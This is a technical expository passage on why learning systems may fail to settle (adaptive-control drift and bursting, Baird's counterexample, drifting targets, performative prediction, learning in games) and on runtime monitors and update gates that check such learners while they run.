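Drift can also produce failures that come and go. Anderson analysed this in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). Annaswamy and Fradkov retell an example in which a controller has to hold a machine's output y at 1. In the simplest case the machine is next y = y + u and the controller applies u = −θ₁y + θ₂, which gives

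next y = (1 − θ₁)y + θ₂

Once y = 1, any pair with θ₁ = θ₂ keeps it there. The data then stay the same and do not determine where on this line the pair lies, so small disturbances can gradually move the pair along the line. At (1, 1), a deviation from the target disappears in one step. At (2.1, 2.1), every step multiplies the deviation by −1.1, so the output oscillates more and more strongly. The oscillation makes the data informative again, and the learner corrects its parameters until the output settles, after which the drift can resume.

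If a learner keeps bursting, its error repeatedly returns to ε or below but never stays there, so it satisfies □◇(error ≤ ε) but not ◇□(error ≤ ε). A long quiet period is weak evidence that the learner has settled, because its parameters can drift while the data are quiet.

### Dead zones, leakage and projection

Engineers have three standard fixes for drift, each of which changes the learning rule. We illustrate their effects using the gain k, with a = 1 and d = 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

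A dead zone switches learning off while the deviation is small. If k′ = x² only when |x| > 0.05, the gain k stops growing at 3, where x ≈ 0.1/(k − 1) has fallen to 0.05. The parameter converges again, but x only comes within 0.05 of its target. With a disturbance of up to D and a dead zone of width δ on either side, k can drift up to about a + D/δ. The designer therefore needs a bound on the disturbance to ensure the machine can tolerate this gain.

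Leakage, also known as σ-modification, pulls the parameter back towards zero:

k′ = x² − σk

With σ = 0.01, the gain settles near 1.75 and the deviation near 0.13. Leakage keeps both bounded under any bounded disturbance, but it worsens the behaviour when d = 0. Once x is almost zero, the gain decays until it is too small to stabilise the machine. From x = 1 and k = 0, the deviation falls almost to zero, then bursts to about 0.7 after roughly 200 time units. Later bursts are smaller, and the system settles at k = 1 and x = 0.1, whereas x would have tended to zero without leakage. Cao and colleagues also note that bursting can occur with or without leakage if excitation is missing.

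Projection keeps the parameter inside a fixed range. In the discrete-time machine, capping k at 2 means that 1.2 − k never falls below −0.8. The disturbed run then settles at k = 2 with a deviation of about 0.056. The cap also stabilises the undisturbed run from x = 10, which previously grew without bound. The state now goes to 12, −9.6 and 7.68 and decays towards zero. Projection guarantees the safety property □(k ≤ 2) on every trace, even before the learner settles, but the designer must know a safe range that contains a good gain. Here k converges because it never falls and cannot exceed 2. Under other learning rules, the parameter may keep moving inside the range forever.

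| Repair | Property restored for k | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Converges | Deviation only within δ of zero |
| Leakage | Stays bounded | Lasting deviation and possible bursts, even without a disturbance |
| Projection | Stays in the chosen range | A safe range must be known |

Unmodelled dynamics are harder to handle than bounded disturbances. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection to prove robustness to these dynamics for linear machines whose full state the controller can measure. Their proof also removes an earlier restriction on the machine's starting state.

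Strong excitation can make it unnecessary to modify the learning rule. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a 1986 theorem for machines whose state can be measured, in which the unmodified rule keeps all signals bounded if the excitation exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. The machine then has to keep moving enough to provide that excitation.

Some disturbances come from the controller's own limits. If a motor cannot deliver the requested force, the shortfall acts as a disturbance of known size. Annaswamy and colleagues subtract its estimated effect from the error that drives learning. They tested this on a simulated quadrotor that had to land on a moving platform after one propeller lost 75% of its thrust. The success rate was 0% with a policy trained beforehand, 4% with ordinary adaptation, and 27% with adaptation and the correction.

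### Baird's counterexample

Coverage is enough for a table but not for a learner whose states share weights. Suppose state s leads to state s′, which leads back to itself, and every reward is 0. The learner estimates the value of s as w and that of s′ as 2w, so w = 0 is exactly right. With γ = 0.9, temporal-difference learning has these effects:

- An update at s has error 0.9·2w − w = 0.8w and multiplies w by 1 + 0.8α.
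- An update at s′ has error 0.9·2w − 2w = −0.2w. The feature of s′ is 2, so the update multiplies w by 1 − 0.4α.

A run that starts at s visits it once and then stays in s′, so w tends to zero. But if the learner draws half of its updates from each state, for example from stored data, w grows without bound. With α = 0.1, each pair of updates multiplies w by 1.08·0.96 ≈ 1.037. This happens even though coverage holds, since both states appear infinitely often. Step sizes of 1/t do not prevent this growth, because the growth rates still have an infinite sum. The cause is that the data are off-policy, meaning their mix of states differs from the one the evaluated policy would produce.

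Leemon Baird published the best-known example of this kind in 1995. The version in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook has seven states and eight weights. The estimate is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each state i from 1 to 6, and w₇ + 2w₈ for state 7. All rewards are 0 and γ = 0.99. The policy under evaluation always moves to state 7, while the policy that collects the data visits all seven states equally often.

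The weights start at 1, except for w₇ = 10, so the first estimate for state 7 is 12. Its true value is 0, and setting all weights to 0 would make every estimate exact. Instead, with a step size of 0.01 and each update averaged over the seven states to remove noise, the estimate for state 7 reaches about 680 after 1,000 updates and eventually doubles about every 290 updates.

Baird's remedy was to follow the gradient of the squared error, including the target's dependence on w. At s, this multiplies w by 1 − 0.64α, so w shrinks. But when transitions are random, an unbiased version needs two independent next states from the same state, which a running machine can rarely provide. Gradient temporal-difference methods, which Sutton, Maei and colleagues introduced in 2009, avoid this requirement by learning a second set of weights that tracks the average error. They converge with linear estimates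 and off-policy data under suitable conditions.

Another approach computes the targets from a slowly changing copy of the weights, called a target network. In 2021 Zhang, Yao and Whiteson proved convergence for linear learners that combine such a copy with projection and a penalty on large weights. The penalty acts like leakage, and it too moves the final weights away from the unpenalised solution.

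## Assumptions about change: drifting targets, feedback and other learners

Nearly every convergence proof assumes a stationary environment, one whose statistical laws do not change. If those laws change, there may be no single correct value for the parameter to converge to. Zhang's theorem for Q-learning, for instance, requires the probabilities of the next state to stay fixed. But viewers' tastes and patients' insulin needs change, and sometimes the learner causes the change.

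### Following a moving target

The convergence proof for the averaging learner showed that V = (θ − μ)² tends to zero. If μ moves, V can rise however good the updates are, and the Robbins–Siegmund theorem applies only if these rises have a finite sum. If the total distance μ moves is finite, μ converges and θ converges to the same limit. Under steady drift the total distance is infinite, so this argument does not apply.

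Suppose that μ rises by 0.01 after every reading and there is no noise. With a constant step size of 0.1, the lag L = μ − θ becomes 0.9L + 0.01 after each reading, so it tends to 0.1. With step size 1/(t + 1), θ is the average of all past readings, so the lag is about half the total rise, or about 5 after 1,000 readings and 50 after 10,000.

Every step size that shrinks to zero eventually fails to track steady drift. If the lag stayed below some bound B, each update would move θ by at most αB, which eventually drops below the drift of 0.01 per reading, so the lag would grow past B. Steps of 1/√t only delay this, and the lag reaches about 1 after 10,000 readings. Shrinking steps can still work if the drift slows down faster than they do. For example, a target of log t moves by about 1/t at step t. The plain average, which uses steps of 1/t, ends up trailing it by 1, but with steps of 1/√t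 the lag shrinks to zero.

A larger constant step reduces the lag but lets in more noise. If μ drifts by δ per step and the noise has variance σ², the long-run mean squared error is

(δ/α)² + ασ²/(2 − α)

The first term comes from the lag and the second from the noise. With δ = 0.01 and σ = 1:

| Step size α | Lag | Standard deviation from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
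| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 0.072 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The best step size α here is about 0.072. When α is small, the best value is roughly (2δ/σ)^(2/3), so if the drift is eight times as fast, the best step is four times as large. A designer therefore has to estimate how fast the environment will change in order to choose α well.

A persistence property can still hold under drift if it describes the error instead of the parameter. Suppose the noise stays between −1 and 1, α = 0.1, and μ moves by at most 0.01 per step. If the current error is e, the next error is at most 0.9|e| + 0.11 in size, so the error eventually stays within 1.2 on every trace, even though θ may rise forever.

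### Recovery instead of persistence

When the environment changes in jumps, ◇□P fails if the jumps never stop, because each one may push the parameter out of its band. A more suitable specification is that after each change the parameter re-enters its band within N steps and stays there, unless another change comes first. Let s be the number of steps since the latest change. The recovery property is then

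□(s ≥ N → P)

If the changes eventually stop, s grows past N and ◇□P follows. Unlike ◇□P, recovery can be refuted by a finite record, because a single step with s ≥ N and P false violates it. In practice, though, an observer can rarely see s, which is part of the environment model, and usually has to infer changes from the data.

Suppose the averaging learner has α = 0.1 and noise of at most 1, μ jumps at arbitrary times to arbitrary values between 0 and 10, and θ starts in that range. All readings then lie between −1 and 11, and so does θ, so the error is never more than 11 in size. As before, max(|e| − 1, 0) shrinks by at least 10% per step while μ stays put. This quantity is never more than 10, so it is below 0.1 after 44 steps without a jump. Therefore, with N = 44 and P defined as "θ is within 1.1 of μ", recovery holds on every trace.

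This proof needs a limit on the size of the jumps, because larger jumps take longer to correct and no single N would be enough for all of them. It needs no limit on how often they come, but if μ jumps every 40 steps, s never reaches 44 and the property holds vacuously. To guarantee that θ spends any time in its band, the designer must also assume a minimum gap between changes or a limit on their average rate. The average dwell-time condition that Hespanha and Morse used for switching controllers works here too. If changes come at most once every τ steps on average, θ is outside its band for at most a fraction N/τ of the time in the long run, which is 4.4% for N = 44 and τ = 1,000.

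The step sizes that give convergence in a stationary environment make recovery very slow when the environment changes. For example, if the mean stays fixed for a million readings and then jumps by 5, the plain average takes four million more readings to come within 1 of the new mean.

| Assumption about μ | What one can prove for the averaging learner |
|---|---|
| Total movement is finite | θ converges to the limit of μ, with suitable shrinking steps |
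| Speed is at most δ per step | The error eventually stays within a band widened by δ/α, with a constant step and bounded noise |
| Jumps stay within a known range | Recovery within N steps, with a constant step and bounded noise |
| The same, and jumps are rare | θ is also inside its band for most of the time |

### Data that respond to the predictions

The changes so far have come from outside the learner, but *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies changes that a model's own predictions cause. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper describes the environment by a map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of the data that arise when a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that arose under the last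 model. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that arise under it gives the same model.

In this example, θ is a forecast of a quantity whose average m(θ) depends on the forecast. With the squared loss ½(z − θ)² for an outcome z, full retraining replaces θ with m(θ), while the averaging learner with α = ½ moves θ only halfway to m(θ). The stable point is 10 in all three cases below, and the last two columns show how one update changes the distance from it.

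| Response m(θ) | Full retraining | Averaging with α = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 0.5θ | × 0.5 | × 0.75 |
| 22 − 1.2θ | × −1.2 | × −0.1 |
| −2 + 1.2θ | × 1.2 | × 1.1 |

In the first case, retraining from 0 gives 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on. In the second, people react against the forecast, as drivers do when they avoid a road where a jam is forecast. Retraining from 9 gives 11.2, 8.56 and 11.73. Each result overshoots the stable point by more than the last, but smaller steps prevent this. In the third case, the forecast reinforces itself, and no positive step size brings it to the stable point.

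The general condition for convergence uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves per unit change in θ. The loss must curve upwards in θ by at least γ everywhere (strong convexity), and its gradient must change by at most β per unit change in θ or in the data (joint smoothness). Perdomo and colleagues prove that if

ε < γ/β

retraining converges to a unique stable point. Changing θ by one unit shifts the data by at most ε and therefore the gradient by at most βε. Because the loss has curvature γ, its minimum then moves by at most βε/γ. When this factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction, like the update behind Q-learning. For the forecasts, β = γ = 1, so the condition is that the slope of m lies between −1 and 1.

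*Performative Prediction* also gives counterexamples for each assumption, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that retraining has no convergence guarantee if any of them fails. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weak the feedback is. For example, if the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ, then for any ε > 0 retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever from any start except 0. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that once ε reaches γ/β, gradient descent fails on some problems for every choice of positive step sizes.

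Retraining on older data as well relaxes the limit slightly. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) measures the strength of feedback on a different scale, where retraining on the latest model's data converges if the strength is below 1. Using data from the two latest models raises this limit to 2/√3, about 1.15. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that when ε is just above γ/β, even approximating a stable point is PPAD-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem with no known fast general method.

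A stable model does not necessarily perform well. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature X is 1 or −1 and a coin lands heads with probability ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX, while the model predicts ½ + θX. The only stable value is θ = 0.25, where the predictions are exactly right and the average squared error is 0.1875. At θ = 0.333 the predictions are too extreme, but the coin is more biased and so easier to predict, and the error falls to 0.1833. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a problem in which the only stable point has the highest loss of all. For ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining reliably converges to this point. Good performance therefore needs a separate proof from convergence.

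### Stable mixtures of models

Decisions based on a cut-off violate the sensitivity assumption, because a tiny change in the prediction can change the outcome a great deal. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In the simplest model of this, the prediction θ lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if θ < ½ and 0 otherwise. This model has no stable point, and retraining on the latest outcome makes θ alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

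Farina and Perdomo prove that any deterministic no-regret learner produces a stable mixture of models. The mixture picks one of the learner's models θ₁, …, θ_T at random each time. On the data that the mixture generates, no single fixed model would have an expected loss lower than the mixture's by more than regret/T, where regret is the learner's total loss over T steps minus that of the best fixed model. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond to a model, because regret bounds hold even if each loss depends on the model the learner has just chosen, and the random differences between sampled and expected losses average to zero. For convex losses, gradient descent within a region of diameter D, with gradients of size at most G, guarantees a difference of at most 1.5GD/√T. When GD = 1, this bound is 0.015 after 10,000 steps.

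In the cut-off example, suppose the learner retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest. Starting from 1, θ takes the values 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, …. It converges to ½, but the outcomes keep alternating between 0 and 1. If an engineer froze θ at ½ because it had settled, every later outcome would be 0 and the model would no longer fit its data. The mixture does fit, because it keeps producing both outcomes. In general, the theorem does not show that the latest parameter settles, so it does not prove ◇□P. One can still stop learning by saving the T models and continuing to draw from them at random.

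A reinforcement learner can produce this kind of feedback by itself, because its policy determines which data it sees next. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) discusses policy oscillation, in which a learner with approximate values cycles between policies indefinitely because each policy produces data that make another one look better.

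### Learners that face other learners

When two learners interact, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has a stationary environment while the other is learning. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The only one in this game is for both players to show heads with probability ½.

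Let p and q be the players' probabilities of heads. Under the replicator dynamics, mentioned earlier, they change as follows:

- p′ = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)
- q′ = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

Differentiating shows that p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant. This product is 0.04 at the starting point p = 0.8, q = 0.5 and 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the players can never reach the equilibrium. They circle it, passing through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) before returning to (0.8, 0.5). The weaker recurrence property, "infinitely often near the equilibrium", also fails. Yet both players have excellent regret bounds, and their average probabilities over time converge to ½.

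Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove this for a large family of rules called follow the regularised leader. Such a rule chooses the strategy with the highest total past payoff after subtracting a penalty that favours mixing. In every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all options, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof uses the differences between the options' accumulated payoffs. The dynamics of these differences preserve volume, so a region of starting points cannot shrink to a single point, and a conserved quantity like the product above keeps the differences bounded. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then implies the result. If no equilibrium uses all options, the probability of playing the unused ones falls to zero and play can keep cycling among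 the rest. Play converges to a point only if the game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomising.

This theorem rules out convergence of actual play only for one family of rules in continuous time, and small changes to a rule can matter. Suppose each player updates in steps, changing the log-odds of heads by 0.1 times its latest payoff advantage. Near the equilibrium, the distance from it then doubles about every 139 steps. If the players replace the latest advantage with twice that advantage minus the previous one, the distance halves about every 137 steps. This second rule is a form of optimistic mirror descent, which converges in zero-sum games.

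Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, restrict the rule much less and prove a result about one specific game, which has two players with three options each and whose equilibria form a closed loop in the space of strategies. Under any rule that is continuous, deterministic and memoryless, so that the current strategies alone determine the next ones, there are starting points from which the players must cycle, settle on something that is not an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium. The proof is topological. If the loop attracted every starting point, it would need to have the same number of holes as the whole strategy space, which has none.

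The same holds for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the argument works for ε up to about 0.09. It also covers all games with payoffs close enough to this one's. The theorem does not rule out random rules, some of which almost surely reach approximate equilibria, or rules with memory, such as the optimistic one.

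For nondegenerate games, which exclude special cases like the loop, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that converges to exact equilibria. The rule moves directly toward an equilibrium chosen in advance, so someone must already have solved the game. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable: if every game had a convergent rule whose steps are easy to compute, then all PPAD problems would have fast algorithms.

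These results mean that a verifier cannot conclude that two learners converge together from proofs that each converges alone. A proof for the pair has to include both learning rules in the state of the combined system. If play cycles instead of settling, the verifier can still specify regret, average behaviour or limits on each player's actions.

### Should a learner stabilise at all?

Some researchers regard stabilisation as the wrong goal. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) argues that a learner that keeps adapting can beat every converging one even if the environment never changes. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes the experiments in detail. In one, an agent wanders at random among 20 positions, of which ten adjoining ones are black and ten are white. It sees the colour only when it looks, and has to predict it using a single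 adjustable number. The best constant prediction is a 50% chance of black, with an average loss of 0.69. An agent that looked on 80% of steps and used a large constant step size had a loss of 0.10. When the agent looked on 20% of steps, the best loss was 0.45. Extremely large step sizes did worse than the constant prediction.

Koop also reports a test on the game of Go, played on a 5 × 5 board. One program learned a single set of weights from 250,000 practice games against itself. The other relearned its weights before every move from 10,000 simulated games that started at the current position. The second program used less than half the computing time for training, and won 62.5% of games when both evaluated single points on the board and 86.5% when both used patterns of up to 3 × 3. Neither program had enough memory to represent every position exactly, so specialising in the current game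 helped.

In the colour experiment, w mainly stores the last colour seen. A fixed program that stored this colour separately could make similar predictions without learning. So whether a learner "never settles" depends partly on which stored numbers count as parameters and which as ordinary memory. Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their definition of continual reinforcement learning. Apart from a trivial exception, any problem that meets this definition stops being continual if one chooses a different set of fixed agents for the learner to search through.

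Continued learning is easier to justify when the environment really changes. Abel and colleagues tested Q-learning in a world that switches among ten sets of rules with probability 0.001 per step. A learner with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward on average than one whose step size shrank to zero, a result they call unsurprising. The recovery property suits such a world because switches are rare. If a learner needs 100 steps to recover, it has time to do so after about 90% of switches.

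A parameter that stops changing is much easier to check than one that keeps adapting, because a verifier can examine it once and investigators know which version was running after an accident. Fast adaptation also makes a learner easier to mislead. If θ = 10 and the step size α = 0.1, seven false readings of 20 move θ to 15.2, whereas a plain average of 1,000 earlier readings would move from 10 to only 10.07. No step size can make the learner follow real changes quickly and false ones slowly if the readings look the same. Abel and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent ever stops its search, so a verifier cannot count on a general test for unfamiliar learners.

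These arguments conflict only if the specification requires the parameter itself to stop. Users usually need the parameter to stay in a safe range and to recover quickly after a change, and a learner can achieve both while the parameter keeps moving. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which advocates learning at every time step, suggests learning more slowly about parts of the environment that appear stable and faster when they start to change. A learner can also combine a slow part with a fast one. Koop reports results for a Go program by David Silver, which played on a 9 × 9 board against the weakest level of an established program. Silver's program won 5% of games with long-term weights alone, 18% with weights relearned during the game, and 32% with both.

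Engineers can also make the fast part fade. In a variant of the colour experiment, Koop multiplied w by a constant below 1 at every step, much like leakage in adaptive control. This improved predictions when the agent rarely looked. With a constant of 0.9, an agent that is 98% sure of black and then stops looking is 52% sure after 36 steps. When data stop arriving, such a learner returns to a default that engineers can check in advance.

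## Checks made while the learner runs

Every guarantee so far depends on assumptions about the data, and a proof made before deployment cannot show that the real data meet them. Engineers can add monitors and update gates to check the system while it runs. A monitor reports whether a stated property holds. An update gate tests each proposed parameter change and lets it take effect only if it passes.

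### What a finite record can show

A monitor has only a finite record of a trace, and no finite record can confirm or refute ◇□P. Suppose the averaging learner with α = ½ has so far produced 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375, and P is "θ lies between 9 and 11". If every later reading is 10, θ stays in the band and ◇□P is true. If the later readings repeat 14, 8, 6, 12, θ keeps leaving the band and ◇□P is false. Any other finite record could also continue either way.

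| Property | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| □P | no | yes, with one violation |
| ◇P | yes, with one occurrence | no |
| ◇□P | no | no |
| □◇P | no | no |

The record can prove ◇□P under an assumption that excludes some continuations. If all later readings lie between 9 and 11, each update moves θ towards a value in that range, so θ can never leave the band after reaching 9.375. A monitor can detect a violation of this assumption from a single reading outside the range.

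### Bounded substitutes

Without such an assumption, a monitor has to check a property with time limits. For example, it can require that P hold for W consecutive steps before a deadline T. The monitor can always decide this by step T, but a learner can pass without ever settling. In Calliess's counterexample about regret, the loss is 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and tiny at most other steps. With W = 1,000 and T = 2,100, this learner passes because its loss stays tiny from step 1,025 to step 2,047, even though the loss returns to 1 at step 2,048.

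Slow drift can make the same test pass when it shouldn't. In the discrete-time machine with a constant disturbance of 0.1, the deviation x drops below 0.1 after about 215 steps and keeps shrinking while the gain slowly rises. A test with W = 1,000 and T = 1,500 passes about 1,000 steps before the machine becomes unstable.

The test can also fail a learner that settles after the deadline. The Q-learning entry with step sizes 1/(n + 1) needed about 5 billion updates to come within 1 of its true value, so it would fail with a deadline of 1 billion updates even though it converges.

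A stricter test requires P to hold at every step from T onwards. One later violation shows that it doesn't, but no amount of monitoring can confirm that it does, and a long run without violations may be weak evidence. For example, the averaging learner's error is outside its band about once every six years, so a monitor would probably record no violation in the first year, even though violations almost surely never stop.

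One can instead watch the size of the updates, which requires no knowledge of the target. But updates can shrink towards zero while the parameter keeps swinging, as an earlier example showed.

If P holds in 1,000 independent checks, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.3% of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But successive values of θ are not independent. With α = 0.1, about 35% of any deviation remains after ten steps, so checks must be much more than ten steps apart to be nearly independent. The bound also applies only under present conditions, and it does not imply that P will eventually hold permanently.

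### Has the learner seen enough data?

*Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) proposes a monitor that estimates how wrong a learner could still be because it has too little data. In the paper's fictional example, a police department uses reinforcement learning to schedule a night patrol. Every hour from midnight to 6 am, the system sends a car to the docks, the slums or the bus station. A state consists of the hour and the car's location, which gives 18 states with three actions each. The reward is between 0 and 3, depending on the severity of any crime the patrol spots.

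The learner gathers data with a fixed exploratory policy, and the monitor repeats these steps:

1. Read the current policy and the stored transitions, each of which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.
2. Estimate the probability of each next state and the average rewards.
3. From these estimates, calculate each state's value, the expected discounted reward under the policy.
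4. Estimate the bias and standard deviation of each value, with formulas that Mannor and colleagues published in 2007. They measure the systematic and random errors that come from having limited data.
5. Divide both by the value and compare the results with thresholds.

In the example, the relative bias must be below 5% and the relative standard deviation below 2% in every state. (The paper's formula sets these limits, but the sentence after it swaps them.) The monitor reports "unverified" until the learner has tried every action in every state, then "violated" until both numbers are below their limits, and then "satisfied". In a simulation, both numbers fell towards zero. When the monitor first reported "satisfied", the actual error in the values was smaller than the estimated bias.

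Requiring all 54 state-action pairs to have been seen is a serious restriction. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state never tries 36 of them, so the result stays "unverified" forever. The formulas also omit error terms that shrink as the least-visited pair gets more visits, so they are least reliable just after the last pair gets its first visit.

The monitor's verdict depends on the data, not on the learner's table. A learner with step size 0 would get the verdict "satisfied" once enough data had arrived, although it had learned nothing. The monitor also assumes a stationary environment. If crime moved to other districts, thousands of old transitions would keep the estimated errors small while the values became wrong.

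A second check compares the current policy with an estimate of the best one. The monitor uses a random 5% of the data to choose the best policy and the rest to evaluate it, because using the same data for both would favour actions that did well by luck. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two policies' values. In the example, the lower end must be at least 50% and the upper end at least 70% in every state.

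The third check forecasts how long the learner will take to re-evaluate a policy, for example after the rewards change. If every state receives one update per sweep, the change in values during each sweep is at most 1 − α(1 − γ) times the previous change. With α = 0.75 and γ = 0.5, this factor is 0.625. Rewards between 0 and 3 give values between 0 and 6, so the first change is at most 6, and about 10.2 sweeps bring it below 0.05. A fixed schedule visits each of the six relevant states once every six transitions, so this takes about 61 transitions. The monitor forecast 62, and the simulated learner needed about 30.

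This forecast is not a strict bound, because it treats one visit to each state as equivalent to a full sweep. The error can also exceed 0.05 when the change is below 0.05, because with a factor of 0.625 the remaining changes could add up to 0.05/0.375, or about 0.13.

### Watching the assumptions

Many specifications in earlier sections have the form A → ◇□P. A monitor can't check ◇□P, but it can often check the assumption A, and so report when the proof stops applying. How well this works depends on A.

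| Assumption | What a monitor can check |
|---|---|
| Readings stay in a stated range | Every reading |
| Persistent excitation | The inputs in each window of T steps |
| Coverage | Only a version with a time limit, such as "every action in every state at least once in N steps" |
| Stationary environment | Only statistically, by comparing recent data with older data |
| Noise has mean 0 | Nothing, if the readings are the only evidence |

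To check excitation, the monitor sums the matrices φφᵀ over the window and computes the smallest eigenvalue of the sum. Four inputs of (1, 1) give [[4, 4], [4, 4]], whose eigenvalues are 8 and 0. The zero eigenvalue means that the data leave one direction undetermined, even though the learner that settled on (2, 2) instead of (3, 1) had no prediction error. No similar check works for the last row of the table, because a constant sensor bias has the same effect on the data as a different mean.

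When an assumption is violated, the proof no longer applies, although the learner may not have failed. Engineers must decide in advance how the system should respond, for example by freezing the parameters or switching to a fixed controller.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone controller that adjusts continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. The drone starts with a standard model of its motion that leaves out the wind. Twice a second, a neural network updates its estimate of the missing part from flight data. Ten times a second, another module compares the network's predictions with measurements, giving recent errors more weight, and calculates a bound that the next error should satisfy with a chosen probability. A hundred times a second, the controller considers the actions that are safe for every model error within the bound and picks the one closest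 to the desired action. The drone therefore flies more cautiously after large errors.

A 38-gram quadrotor flew in a figure of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. The safety argument depends on the dynamics and the flight path being smooth enough, but not on the network's weights ever settling. The chosen probability applies to each bound separately, so some bounds will probably fail on a long flight.

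### Rechecking a plan after each change

Monitors detect trouble after a parameter has changed, whereas an update gate can prevent the change. Cursor, for example, tests each Composer version before release. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) describes a gate for agents whose plans are finite automata. Engineers verify the initial plan by model checking. The agent then rechecks the plan each time it modifies it during operation, and tries another modification or a repair if the check fails.

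Gordon's example has two planetary rovers and a lander. One rover collects samples, the other carries them to the lander, and the lander also transmits data to Earth. Two properties must survive every change:

- □¬(the second rover delivers and the lander transmits)
- □(the first rover delivers → ◇ the lander receives)

Gordon calls the first kind an invariance property and the second a response property.

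Rechecking takes time, so the paper identifies changes that cannot break a property. Suppose the lander's transmitter fails and the agent deletes the action "transmit" from its plan. No recheck is necessary, because deletion only removes traces, and the property already held on every trace. The same argument applies to ◇□P and any other property of single traces. However, deletion may leave the agent in a state with no permitted action. The plan then has no infinite trace from that state, and the property holds vacuously, so the gate should also check that the plan can always continue.

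Other changes are safe only for some properties. Suppose a plan moves from state 1 to 2 to 3 and then stays in 3, and P is true only in state 3, so ◇□P holds. If a change makes the plan go from 3 back to 1 instead of staying in 3, it cycles through all three states and ◇□P fails. But the change doesn't make any new state reachable, so anything that was true of every reachable state is still true.

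| Change to the plan | "Always" properties of states | Response and persistence properties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition | preserved | preserved |
| Redirect a transition to a state that was already reachable | preserved | recheck |
| Add a transition to a new state | recheck | recheck |

When a change requires a recheck, Gordon's algorithms examine only the affected part of the plan. One of them was up to half a billion times as fast as rechecking the whole plan.

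The two kinds of property also differ when the agent never stops changing its plan. If every version of the plan rules out a forbidden action, the agent never takes it, provided each check covers the state in which the agent switches plans. But a required response may never happen, even if every version guarantees it. Suppose each plan makes the lander receive data within ten steps of starting, but the agent starts a new plan every five steps. Every plan passes its check, yet the lander may never receive any data.

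### Limiting the effect of each switch

Keeping a machine stable raises the same problem, as the controller that alternated between the matrices A and B showed. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) presents a gate that keeps the machine stable through any number of updates to a neural network controller. The gate limits the controller's gain, which here means the largest possible ratio of the total size of its outputs to the total size of its inputs.

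Let total size be the sum of absolute values over time, one of several measures that the theorem allows. The machine, which must already be stable or have a basic stabilising controller, has gain G. Its deviations from the target add up to at most G times the total size of the control signals and disturbances, where the starting state counts as a disturbance. The gate allows update number i, to a controller with gain gᵢ, when the machine's state x satisfies

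G(gᵢ + 1)|x| ≤ rᵢ

The designer chooses the budgets r₁, r₂, r₃, … so that they have a finite sum, and also sets a limit ḡ on the gain of every controller. The proof then has four steps:

1. The new controller starts without memory and receives the current state x as its first input, followed by the disturbances. If the disturbances before the next update add up to wᵢ, its outputs add up to at most gᵢ(|x| + wᵢ).
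2. The machine's deviations in this period therefore add up to at most G(|x| + gᵢ(|x| + wᵢ) + wᵢ), which equals G(gᵢ + 1)(|x| + wᵢ).
3. By the gate's condition, this is at most rᵢ + G(ḡ + 1)wᵢ.
4. Over all periods, the deviations add up to at most the sum of the budgets plus G(ḡ + 1) times the total disturbance. If the total disturbance is finite, so is this sum, and x tends to zero.

For example, let G = 2 and rᵢ = 1. The gate allows a gain of up to 4 when |x| = 0.1, but only 0.25 when |x| = 0.4, and it allows no update when |x| is 0.5 or more. A new controller with a high gain can therefore take over only when the machine is close to its target.

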